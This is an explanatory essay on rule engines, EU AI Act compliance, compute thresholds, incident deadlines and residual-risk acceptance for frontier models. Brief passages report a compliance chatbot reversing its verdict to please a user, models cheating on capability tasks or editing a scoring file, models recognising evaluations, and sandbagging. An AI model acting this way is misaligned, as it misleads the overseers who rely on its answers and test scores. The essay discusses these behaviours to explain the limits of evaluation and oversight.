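# Automated rule engines, legal compliance and the acceptance of residual systemic risk in AI: what rules can decide and what human review must add

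## Rule engines, AI law and the three acts to keep apart

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and the authorities that supervise them, increasingly use software to check AI systems against written requirements. The simplest software of this kind is a rule engine, a program that applies conditions encoded in advance to stated facts and returns a result such as pass, fail or escalate. A developer might use one to track reporting deadlines, test scores or missing documents. People disagree about whether such a result can settle that a system complies with the law or only supply evidence for a person who has to decide. For the most capable models, someone must also decide whether to release a model that is still dangerous to some degree after every safeguard is in place.

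### How a rule engine works

Suppose a developer wants software to watch over its duty to report serious incidents. Five lines are enough:

```
Fact:    incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure = yes
Fact:    hours since the developer learned of it = 31
Fact:    report sent to the authority = no
Rule:    if yes and no report: over 48 hours, fail; over 24, escalate
Result:  escalate
```

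The program looks up the kind of incident, finds no report, compares 31 hours with the 48-hour limit and then with the 24-hour mark, and passes the case to a person. The 48-hour limit comes from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that follow the code have two days to report an incident affecting critical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a non-profit's summary. The 24-hour mark is an invented early warning. It is an example of a trigger, a condition that, once met, starts a duty or an action, such as a notification, a new evaluation or a halt.

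Given the same facts, the engine always returns the same result, and anyone who can read the rule can trace how it got there. The weakness is in the first line. EU law counts an infrastructure failure as a serious incident only if it is a "serious and irreversible disruption", and the engine cannot determine whether this one was. An employee decided that and typed "yes". If the employee had typed "no", the engine would have raised no alarm.

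Unlike a rule engine, a language model can generate a verdict on compliance from a description in ordinary prose or a whole policy document, so nobody has to reduce the case to yes-or-no answers and numbers beforehand. However, its answer can change even when the case stays the same. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found examples of this when they examined twelve compliance checkers, tools that report which legal duties apply to an AI system or whether the system meets them. Ten worked without AI, and eight of those were questionnaires, one of which drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The other two held a conversation with the user, though one of them largely followed a script. Given an identical prompt, a conversational checker produced a wrong result when it ran on GPT-4o and a correct one when it ran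 on GPT-5. In another exchange the checker wrongly classed a system as prohibited, then moved it to a lower risk class when the user objected, which Tao and colleagues read as a tendency to please. This doesn't make rule engines more accurate. A badly encoded condition gives every user the same wrong result, although a reviewer who has the rule can at least find the mistake.

### The EU AI Act and its dates

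The main law here is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits some practices, such as emotion recognition in the workplace. It permits high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, under strict conditions that include risk management, data governance and human oversight. The Act imposes mainly transparency duties on customer-service chatbots and almost no duties on email spam filters.

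General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products, have a separate set of rules. The strictest of these concern systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of such models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. In practice, regulators start from a threshold of training compute. The same article defines risk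 as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it is rarely zero for a very capable model.

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties (a provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model and places it on the market under its own name). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; document serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article sets no numerical requirement for any of these duties.

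These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were to follow on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed them. Under the official text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems that Annex III of the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses subject to the earlier date. Medical devices are subject to the later one. The Omnibus did not change the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). It also did not directly change the enforcement powers over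 general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendment was still under negotiation.

Many texts, including a European Commission answer on AI agents, still give August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems. A rule engine that encodes this old date will keep returning it until somebody edits the rule.

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act impose their own duties on developers of the most advanced models.

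### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

Because Article 55 is so general, independent experts drew up a Code of Practice that describes in more detail how a provider can fulfil it. The EU published the Code on 10 July 2025. Of its three chapters, Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security, only the last deals with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Meta had announced it would not sign.

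The Code is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate means of demonstrating compliance. For companies that adhere to it, the Commission intends to focus on monitoring that adherence. A non-signatory must show by other adequate means that it fulfils the same legal duties, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

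CSET went further and credited the Code with a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that whoever follows it complies with the Act. But Article 55 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. Until such a standard appears, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance. The Act's original wording, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU by an implementing act, but the Omnibus replaced that paragraph with one that contains no such power. Adherence to the Code is therefore good evidence of compliance, but the law does not treat it as proof.

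The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, judges that evidence. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, impose fines, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (European Commission) describes a less formal first step, the technical compliance dialogue, in which the Office and a provider discuss how the provider assesses and reduces its risks. The Office held these dialogues throughout the year before its powers began, and it keeps the formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

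### Checking, determining, accepting

In a hypothetical release, a company has finished a model that falls under Article 55, and its rule engine checks the release file. The file holds an evaluation report for each of the four risks that the Code always requires providers to assess (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation). Every score is below the limit the company set, and the security checklist is complete. The engine returns "all tests passed". This is checking a condition, which means comparing a stated fact with a stated requirement.

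A lawyer at the company then uses the result to consider a different question, whether the company has met its duty to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods. The result shows that the file records certain tests and scores, but not whether they were the right tests. She compares the tests with those that other developers and outside evaluators currently use, finds them adequate, and concludes that the company has met the duty. This is a determination of compliance, which is a conclusion that the law is satisfied, made by someone entitled to make it.

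Her conclusion commits only the company, and the AI Office may reach a different one. When the Office supervises certain AI systems, such as most of those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus requires it to follow a set procedure. The Office must send the company its preliminary findings, respect its rights of defence and give it access to the file before deciding that it has not complied. The Court of Justice can review the decision. The same regulation gives software a supporting role. The Office is to develop a questionnaire, "including through an automated tool", to "facilitate" the work of organisations that must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights. Those organisations remain responsible for complying.

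In the last step of the invented case, an executive decides whether to release the model. She has the lawyer's opinion and a memo from the evaluation team, which believes that a skilled and persistent attacker could still get the model's help in breaking into a hospital network. The safeguards make this unlikely, but the team won't rule it out. She weighs the model's benefits, the harm such an attack would do and how long the safeguards are likely to last, and she decides to release the model. This is risk acceptance, the decision to proceed despite the residual risk, made by someone accountable for that decision.

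Any of these results can change while the others stay the same. If the tests were designed for an earlier generation of models, the engine will still return a pass, but the lawyer should conclude that the company has not met its duty. If the engine returns a fail because a document has the wrong file name, the lawyer may find that the law never required that name. The executive can hold back a model because she doubts the safeguards, even if it passed the engine's checks and the lawyer found no legal problem.

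A colleague can expose a faulty check by rerunning it on corrected facts, but overturning a determination of compliance takes a legal argument and perhaps a court. A bad acceptance of risk is harder to recognise. The executive accepted a probability, so neither an attack on a hospital nor a year without one would by itself show whether she decided well.

The Code complicates this separation by tying the acts together. Signatories set their acceptance criteria in advance and may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. A lawyer checking whether the company adheres to the Code must therefore look for the acceptance decision and the reasons behind it. She can confirm that the decision was made and followed the procedure without making that decision herself.

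Whether software can do the lawyer's part is a separate question from whether it can do the executive's. There is a serious case that it can do the lawyer's. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that AI systems have become too large and change too quickly for human assessors, who may find that a system has changed by the time they finish. They propose an automated "Inspector" that would check at any moment whether a system complies, using encoded rules, a language model, test suites or anything else that works. They also warn that an Inspector without all the relevant facts will pass systems that break the law. Better data and better programs might reduce this problem of missing information, at least where the facts and the law together determine an answer.

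Accepting a risk is a different kind of task. Even when the facts are complete and undisputed, somebody still has to decide whether to impose the remaining danger on other people. A more accurate program gives an executive a better estimate, but the program still can't be held responsible for the release. If a company wrote a rule to release every model that passed all its checks, the people who approved the rule would be accepting the risk in advance, for models they had not yet seen.

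## Automated triggers: what a rule can settle, and where it misfires

Some legal requirements, called bright-line rules, depend on a fact that people can count or date, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the day a report was due. Rule engines handle these rules better than any other part of the law because nobody can dispute whether a given number or date is past a fixed limit. People can still dispute whether the right number or date was entered, and some triggers leave much more room for this than others.

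### The compute threshold

The best-known trigger in the AI Act is based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A general-purpose model comes under the systemic-risk duties if it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51, it is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still gives this figure in the text as amended up to 27 July 2026.

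According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the compute threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know this before the model reaches the threshold, because they reserve computing capacity long before they use it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should therefore estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider reached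 it.

The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act as the guidelines interpret it, so a company that encodes the threshold will want to encode the guidelines' counting method too.

### What counts towards the total

For many large language models, the Commission offers the approximation 6 × P × D for training compute, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The 6 is the usual estimate of operations per parameter per token. About two are for the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and four are for the backward pass, in which the training software works out how to adjust the parameters.

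Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

```
Training run:      6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12)  =  9.0 × 10^24
Synthetic data:                                        2.0 × 10^24
Total:                                                 1.1 × 10^25
```

The training run alone is 10% below the threshold. However, the company also used an older model of the same size to write training text, which took another 2 × 10^24 operations. At two operations per parameter per token, that is enough to generate about ten trillion tokens. The company kept the best one trillion, which are already included in the 15 trillion in the first line, and discarded the rest.

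The model is over the threshold only if the second line counts. On the European Commission's reading, it counts if the synthetic data is not publicly accessible, and this includes the compute for text that was discarded. (In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.) If the company has put the synthetic data on a public website, it may leave that compute out, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. The same model, with the same capabilities, then falls below the threshold, at 9 × 10^24. A rule engine can apply this distinction instantly, but someone must first decide whether data behind a registration form, for example, is publicly accessible.

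A provider also need not count toward the total any compute it spent on evaluations, on failed experiments whose results it discarded, or on auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training. When it distils a model, training a smaller one to imitate a larger one, it need not count the compute used to train the larger model. But if it merges the weights of several models, it must count the compute used to train all of them.

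Even with a complete list, the estimate can be imprecise. A provider may use any estimation method it judges accurate to within 30 per cent. For an estimate of 9 × 10^24, that allows a true value anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the threshold. The provider could therefore follow the guidelines faithfully and still conclude that a model is below the threshold when it is above it.

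The other method in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that peak they achieved. Suppose our company ran 10,000 chips for 21 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the chips averaged 50 per cent of their peak, as the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the total is again about 9 × 10^24. At 56 per cent, it is just over 10^25. An engineer who reads the utilisation off a dashboard may therefore not realise that they are in effect deciding whether the company must notify the Commission.

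Under a related rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 operations.

California and New York set higher compute thresholds than the EU. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists bills from both states among the laws and proposals that tie duties to compute or development cost. California's SB 53, as enacted, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. The invented model is therefore just over the EU threshold but far below the threshold in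 both states. SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and its definition does not mention synthetic data. A company that used its EU compute total to check whether SB 53 applies might therefore be using the wrong figure.

### Rebuttal and designation

A model over the 10^25 threshold is presumed to have systemic risk, but the provider may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, does not. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished, and the European Commission strongly advises it to add other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is likely to use. The Commission then examines whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption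 into question, and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the same test results could fail as an argument one year and succeed two years later. A rule engine could store the results, but to make the comparison it would need a current judgement of what the most advanced models can do.

A provider can't argue that its model falls outside the category because filters and refusals make it safe, since in the Commission's view the model still poses the risks that those measures exist to reduce. Filing arguments doesn't suspend any duties either. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change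 substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

The Commission can also designate a model missed by the threshold because it never reached 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark performance and the model's reach. The provider of a model designated this way can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider.

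A model below the compute threshold can still be subject to systemic-risk duties, because its classification depends on its capabilities and compute only creates a presumption. On the European Commission's reading, a provider must comply from the moment its model has high-impact capabilities, but at present only compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The provider of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations that matched the best in the world would thus have the full systemic-risk duties, even though nothing had required it to report the model. A rule engine that checks only compute would not flag this.

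It is uncertain how often the Commission will use its power to designate. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported from an internal document that the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can use the power without those rules. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), a summary of the same report, lists a review of the compute threshold among the tasks the Commission wanted to pursue. Two months later, in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) noted that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold.

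### Incident deadlines

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* page lists the Code of Practice's deadlines for a first report on a serious incident by type of harm. A company has two days for harm to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

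Adding five days to a date is trivial, but determining the start date is difficult. The five days start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, which may be well after it hears of the incident itself.

Suppose attackers cripple a hospital group's computers on 1 March, and the developer of a large model reads about it in the news that evening. On 3 March a security firm emails to say that the attack code looks like it was generated by the model. On 5 March an engineer finds an account whose logs match parts of the code. On 9 March the company's investigators confirm the link. The possible deadlines are as follows.

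| Date on which the company "became aware" | Report due for a serious cybersecurity breach | Report due for a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March (the email) | 8 March | 5 March |
| 5 March (the matching logs) | 10 March | 7 March |
| 9 March (the confirmation) | 14 March | 11 March |

The engine will compute any of the six dates without error. Choosing among them takes two judgements.

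The company must first decide when it became aware. The wording of the Code is evidence against the last row, because a company must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm. A company that waits for its investigators to be certain has probably waited too long. It is less clear whether the company became aware when it received the email or when it saw the logs. A detailed analysis from a firm with a good record could justify a reasonable suspicion on 3 March, but a one-line guess from a stranger would not.

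The second judgement is about the type of harm. If the hospitals restore their systems from backups after four days, one person could call the disruption reversible, while another could point to the operations cancelled in the meantime and the patients who got worse while they waited. If a patient died, the ten-day category also applies, and the company has to meet the earliest applicable deadline.

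Deciding when an incident is resolved also requires human judgement. While an incident remains unresolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved when the company has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A person has to decide whether a patch and a few closed accounts meet that definition, and enter the answer in the rule engine.

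The first report may have gaps if the company records them, and under the Code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Reporting early therefore has fairly few drawbacks for a company. The company could set its rule engine to start the countdown to the deadline at the first outside warning, and let a named employee stop it only with a written reason. This would still not determine when the company became aware, but leaving an email unopened could no longer postpone the deadline.

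Deadlines in the United States also differ. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after they discover a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Each law defines a covered incident differently, so one event can trigger several deadlines at different times, or only one.

### Trigger points for evaluations

A third group of triggers starts tests. Signatories of the Code must assess a model throughout its life. Between full assessments, they run lighter evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose in advance. The European Commission's text of the Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the computation a model uses while answering) or affordances (what the model can reach and do, for example through tools).

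A company might decide to run its automated tests every time training compute doubles, after each round of fine-tuning and before the model gets a new tool. Automating these triggers has few drawbacks. The engine can start the tests at any hour without anyone having to remember them, a product team in a hurry can't quietly skip them, and an unnecessary run only uses some computing time.

The weak spot is the choice of trigger points, which the Code leaves to the company provided it describes and justifies them. A company that tied every test to training compute would miss an improvement that came from giving the model an hour instead of a minute to work on each answer. Its engine would still correctly report that all scheduled tests had taken place.

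The response to the results is harder to encode. The results may lead the company to test more widely or carry out a full assessment of systemic risk. A full assessment is compulsory before a model goes on the market, which is a clear trigger, and whenever the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for regarding the risks as acceptable. The Code's examples include new tools, further training, changed use and near misses. Software can record that a model has gained access to a web browser and, in a live product, monitor its behaviour for drift. Judging whether the browser undermines the company's original case requires an understanding of that case.

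Other conditions in the Code also combine a number with a judgement. A company can skip some work, including external evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The model must score no higher than the assessed one on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and an engine can compare the scores. But the company must also foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk, and comparing scores can't establish either of these.

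Even date-based triggers can have exceptions. A signatory must send the AI Office an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, but it may skip the update if it is going to release a more capable model within a month. A rule engine that applies this exception relies on a product manager's forecast of the release date, which may slip.

### When the trigger is a test score

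Counting operations and keeping dates are engineering problems. Many companies also want to tie action to what a model can do, and signatories of the Code have to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability. A capability trigger might require a company to stop and carry out a full assessment if its model can complete tasks longer than 40 hours.

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes a measure that would suit such a rule, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depended on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR said none of the three was robust.

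Under the 40-hour rule, development continues with the first value and stops with either of the others. People can get the convenient answer just by choosing a scoring method, without breaking the rule or misreporting a run, and they may not think of that choice as a safety decision.

The company could fix the method in advance, for instance by writing into the rule that every cheated run is a failure. The results would then be consistent but not necessarily right, because a model that cheated may have been unable to do the task honestly or may have found cheating quicker, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Counting every cheated run as a success could instead overstate the model's ability. That error is safer for a rule meant to catch dangerous models, but it could halt work on a model that is good mainly at exploiting the test. When the candidate values differ by a factor of more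 than twenty, an engine for capability triggers should return a third result, "no reliable measurement", and refer the case to a person.

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets and asked them to tell evaluations from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models spotted evaluations more easily in transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than in chats. This is a concern because agent tasks are among the most important tests for dangerous capabilities.

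This experiment measured only whether a model recognises a test, not whether it then behaves differently. The Code also covers behaviour, since its definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and under-performs, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. They must also use fine-tuning, better prompts and more computing time to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. Otherwise, evaluators can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or an inadequate test.

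This makes a capability trigger much better at starting an inquiry than at showing that none is needed. If a model scores above the limit, it either has the capability or gamed the test, and the company has reason to look closer in both cases. A model that scores below the limit may lack the capability, but it may also have held back, or the testers may not have drawn the capability out.

As a modest remedy, the Code requires Signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office requests them. A reader of these samples may notice things the score would not show, such as a model solving a task by editing the scoring file, or remarking that the setting was artificial before giving up. Five samples are unlikely to include behaviour that occurs in one run out of a hundred, so the value of this remedy depends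 heavily on whether the Office requests more.

### The case for crude triggers

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, explains why regulators still start from compute rather than having experts examine each model on its merits. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. A provider can estimate the compute before training and knows it before release, whereas benchmarks can only be run on a finished model. Outsiders can check the figure, at least in part, without seeing a company's secrets. Because large runs are expensive, the threshold mostly burdens companies that can afford the duties. Erben and colleagues concluded that other measures did worse on these points.

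The obvious alternative to a compute threshold is a capability threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that benchmarks alone can't yet provide legal certainty because models soon reach the maximum score, new tests replace old ones and nobody has standardised the method. The submission supported compute as an imperfect indicator for now, with a capability-based route as an additional option. It is a lobbying document, and industry has an interest in predictable thresholds, but the METR figures support its point about certainty.

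Another advantage of fixed triggers is that a company can set them long before a launch, when less is at stake. Shortly before the launch, the company has spent a great deal of money, competitors are close, and the people deciding whether a worrying result justifies a delay may own shares in the company. A limit they set a year earlier is harder to argue away. They can still change it, but under the Code a signatory that updates its safety framework must log how and why it did so, with a version number and a date.

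Commercial pressure may then shift to the inputs. A company that would never change the 10^25 threshold in its rule might choose a lower utilisation figure within the permitted 30 per cent margin. It might publish its synthetic data, distil a small model from a large one whose training it need not count, or keep a modification at 32 per cent of the original compute. Each of these can have an innocent reason, and none requires a false statement. A trigger therefore resists commercial pressure only to the extent that somebody independent can check its inputs.

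Proxies can also misfire even when no one manipulates them, as examples in the guidelines show. The European Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate language, images or video, to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with ten times that amount to transcribe speech meets this criterion, but the Commission does not consider it general-purpose because it can do only one thing. The Commission also accepts that a model can fall short of the criterion and still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

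The 10^25 threshold is over-inclusive in the number of models it covers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the chapter, they warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the following months. Erben and colleagues had recommended using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A fixed threshold can't keep doing that as training runs grow, and Article 51 makes the Commission responsible for adjusting it when necessary.

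A trigger that catches too many models uses up reviewers' attention. The same experts wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, even though they assumed there would be only 5 to 15 providers. If most notifications concern models well behind the frontier, the Office will spend its time on rebuttals and may be slow to reach the one report that matters.

Under-inclusion has become more likely because, as Erben and colleagues explain, the link between the compute used in the main training run and capability has weakened. Models now gain ability from reasoning longer when they are used and from training on data written by other models, and better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these models, along with a great many harmless ones. Adding triggers for benchmark results or numbers of users would catch others, but each trigger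 would bring its own errors.

Dangerous models that the threshold misses are also harder to detect than models it catches by mistake. The provider of a model caught by mistake has good reason to object, and the Act gives it a procedure for doing so. A dangerous model below the threshold triggers no notification, and its provider has no reason to draw attention to it. It will be found only if someone looks for it, so the scientific panel's alerts and the Commission's power to designate models matter more than their rare use might suggest.

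## Whether a rule engine can determine legal compliance

A company that has automated its deadlines and test schedules may also want its rule engine to determine whether a model, or a product built on it, complies with the law. Whether the engine can do so depends partly on what "determine" means, because under the AI Act a provider, a certifier and a public authority can each reach a conclusion about compliance, with different legal effects.

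### Who can determine compliance, and with what effect

For a high-risk system, such as hiring software, the provider is usually the first to judge whether the system complies. Article 43 of the Act lets providers assess most systems listed in Annex III without an outside body. The provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, and checks that development and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, which it must keep for ten years. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for compliance, although no authority has yet agreed that the system complies.

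Neither article stops a provider from using software for much of this work. A rule engine could check the documents and fill in the declaration. But its result has legal effect only because the provider adopts it as its own statement, and the provider remains responsible if the result is wrong.

In some cases the Act requires an independent assessment. The provider of a biometric identification system, for example, may assess its own system only if it has fully applied certain recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The certificate lasts for a limited period, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw it if the system no longer meets the requirements.

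Only a regulator or a court can issue a ruling that binds the provider against its will. A national authority can investigate a system that has both a declaration and a certificate, find that it breaks the law, and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. The provider can challenge that order in court.

| Who decides | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Signed declaration of conformity | A legal condition for selling the system; the provider takes responsibility |
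| Notified body | Certificate | Meets the requirement for outside assessment, where there is one; can expire or be withdrawn |
| Regulator or court | Decision or judgment | Binds the provider, subject to any appeal |

The first two rows have no equivalent for the general-purpose models covered by Article 55. Their providers sign no declaration of conformity and receive no certificate. A provider may conclude that it has met its duties, and signatories of the Code of Practice must send the AI Office reports that support this conclusion. However, the first formal determination comes from the Office, which may never make one.

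### What a presumption of conformity adds

A provider can strengthen its position by following a harmonised standard. Under Article 40, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system or model conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The compute presumption in Article 51, by contrast, works against the provider.

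An authority can still rebut the presumption. Article 79, which sets out how national authorities deal with systems that present a risk, lists shortcomings in the harmonised standards among the possible causes of non-compliance. A provider could therefore satisfy every clause of a standard and still break the law because the standard was inadequate.

Rule engines would be especially useful with a standard written in countable terms. For example, a standard might require providers of hiring software to compare error rates for men and women on at least 10,000 applications. An engine could confirm that the file contained the comparison and that it covered enough applications. The law would then presume compliance, but only with the legal requirements behind that clause. The presumption wouldn't help the provider show that recruiters could properly oversee the software, which is a separate duty.

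The Code of Practice creates no such presumption, and its objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Even an engine that correctly verified every measure in the Code would establish only that the company adheres to the Code.

### The argument against the engine

The case against letting an engine determine compliance has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many duties in AI law are open-textured standards, which use terms such as "appropriate" or "reasonably foreseeable" and leave their application to be settled case by case.
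2. To encode such a standard, somebody has to fix one interpretation in advance.
3. The authority to settle which interpretation is correct lies with regulators and courts.
4. Therefore, when an engine returns "pass", this is evidence of compliance and not a determination of it.

The argument is persuasive for Article 55 as currently written, but each premise needs a qualification, and a legislature could make the third one false.

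### Open texture and the word "appropriate"

The idea of open texture in law comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a 1958 debate with Lon Fuller, which *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) revisits, Hart discussed an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly excludes an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it excludes bicycles or roller skates. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove this uncertainty. Lawmakers can't foresee every situation, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they didn't foresee. If they never considered electric toy cars, for example, somebody else has to weigh a child's pleasure in driving one against keeping the park quiet.

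Fuller objected that even apparently clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. A working military truck that veterans mount in the park as a memorial is a vehicle, but it poses none of the danger that traffic does. An employee could truthfully enter "vehicle = yes", and a rule engine could apply the ban on vehicles exactly as written and wrongly prohibit the memorial.

"Appropriate" is one such term in the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to put appropriate safety mitigations in place throughout a model's life. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. This definition gives a company factors to consider, but "suitable" and "necessary" are themselves open-textured. Best practices and the state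 of the art also change as developers find better methods.

A company might nevertheless try to encode the term. It could test its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them, and write this rule:

```
Fact:    harmful requests blocked in the jailbreak test = 99.2%
Rule:    if at least 99% blocked, mitigations appropriate = yes
Result:  mitigations appropriate = yes
```

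If the safeguard is a filter on the company's own servers, the result may be reasonable. But if the company then publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. The engine still returns "yes", even though the test now provides almost no information about the remaining danger. The Code requires signatories to take their release strategy into account, so an engineer could add a condition for published weights and another for customers who might train the safeguards away. But Hart's first point still applies, because each new condition covers only a case that somebody has thought of.

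His second point arises if the filter also blocks vaccine researchers. The Code's definition doesn't specify how much useful research a company should give up for a small further reduction in risk, so whoever writes the rule has to decide. Researchers have built numerical thresholds for "appropriate" robustness, but any such threshold is a proposal about what the word should mean.
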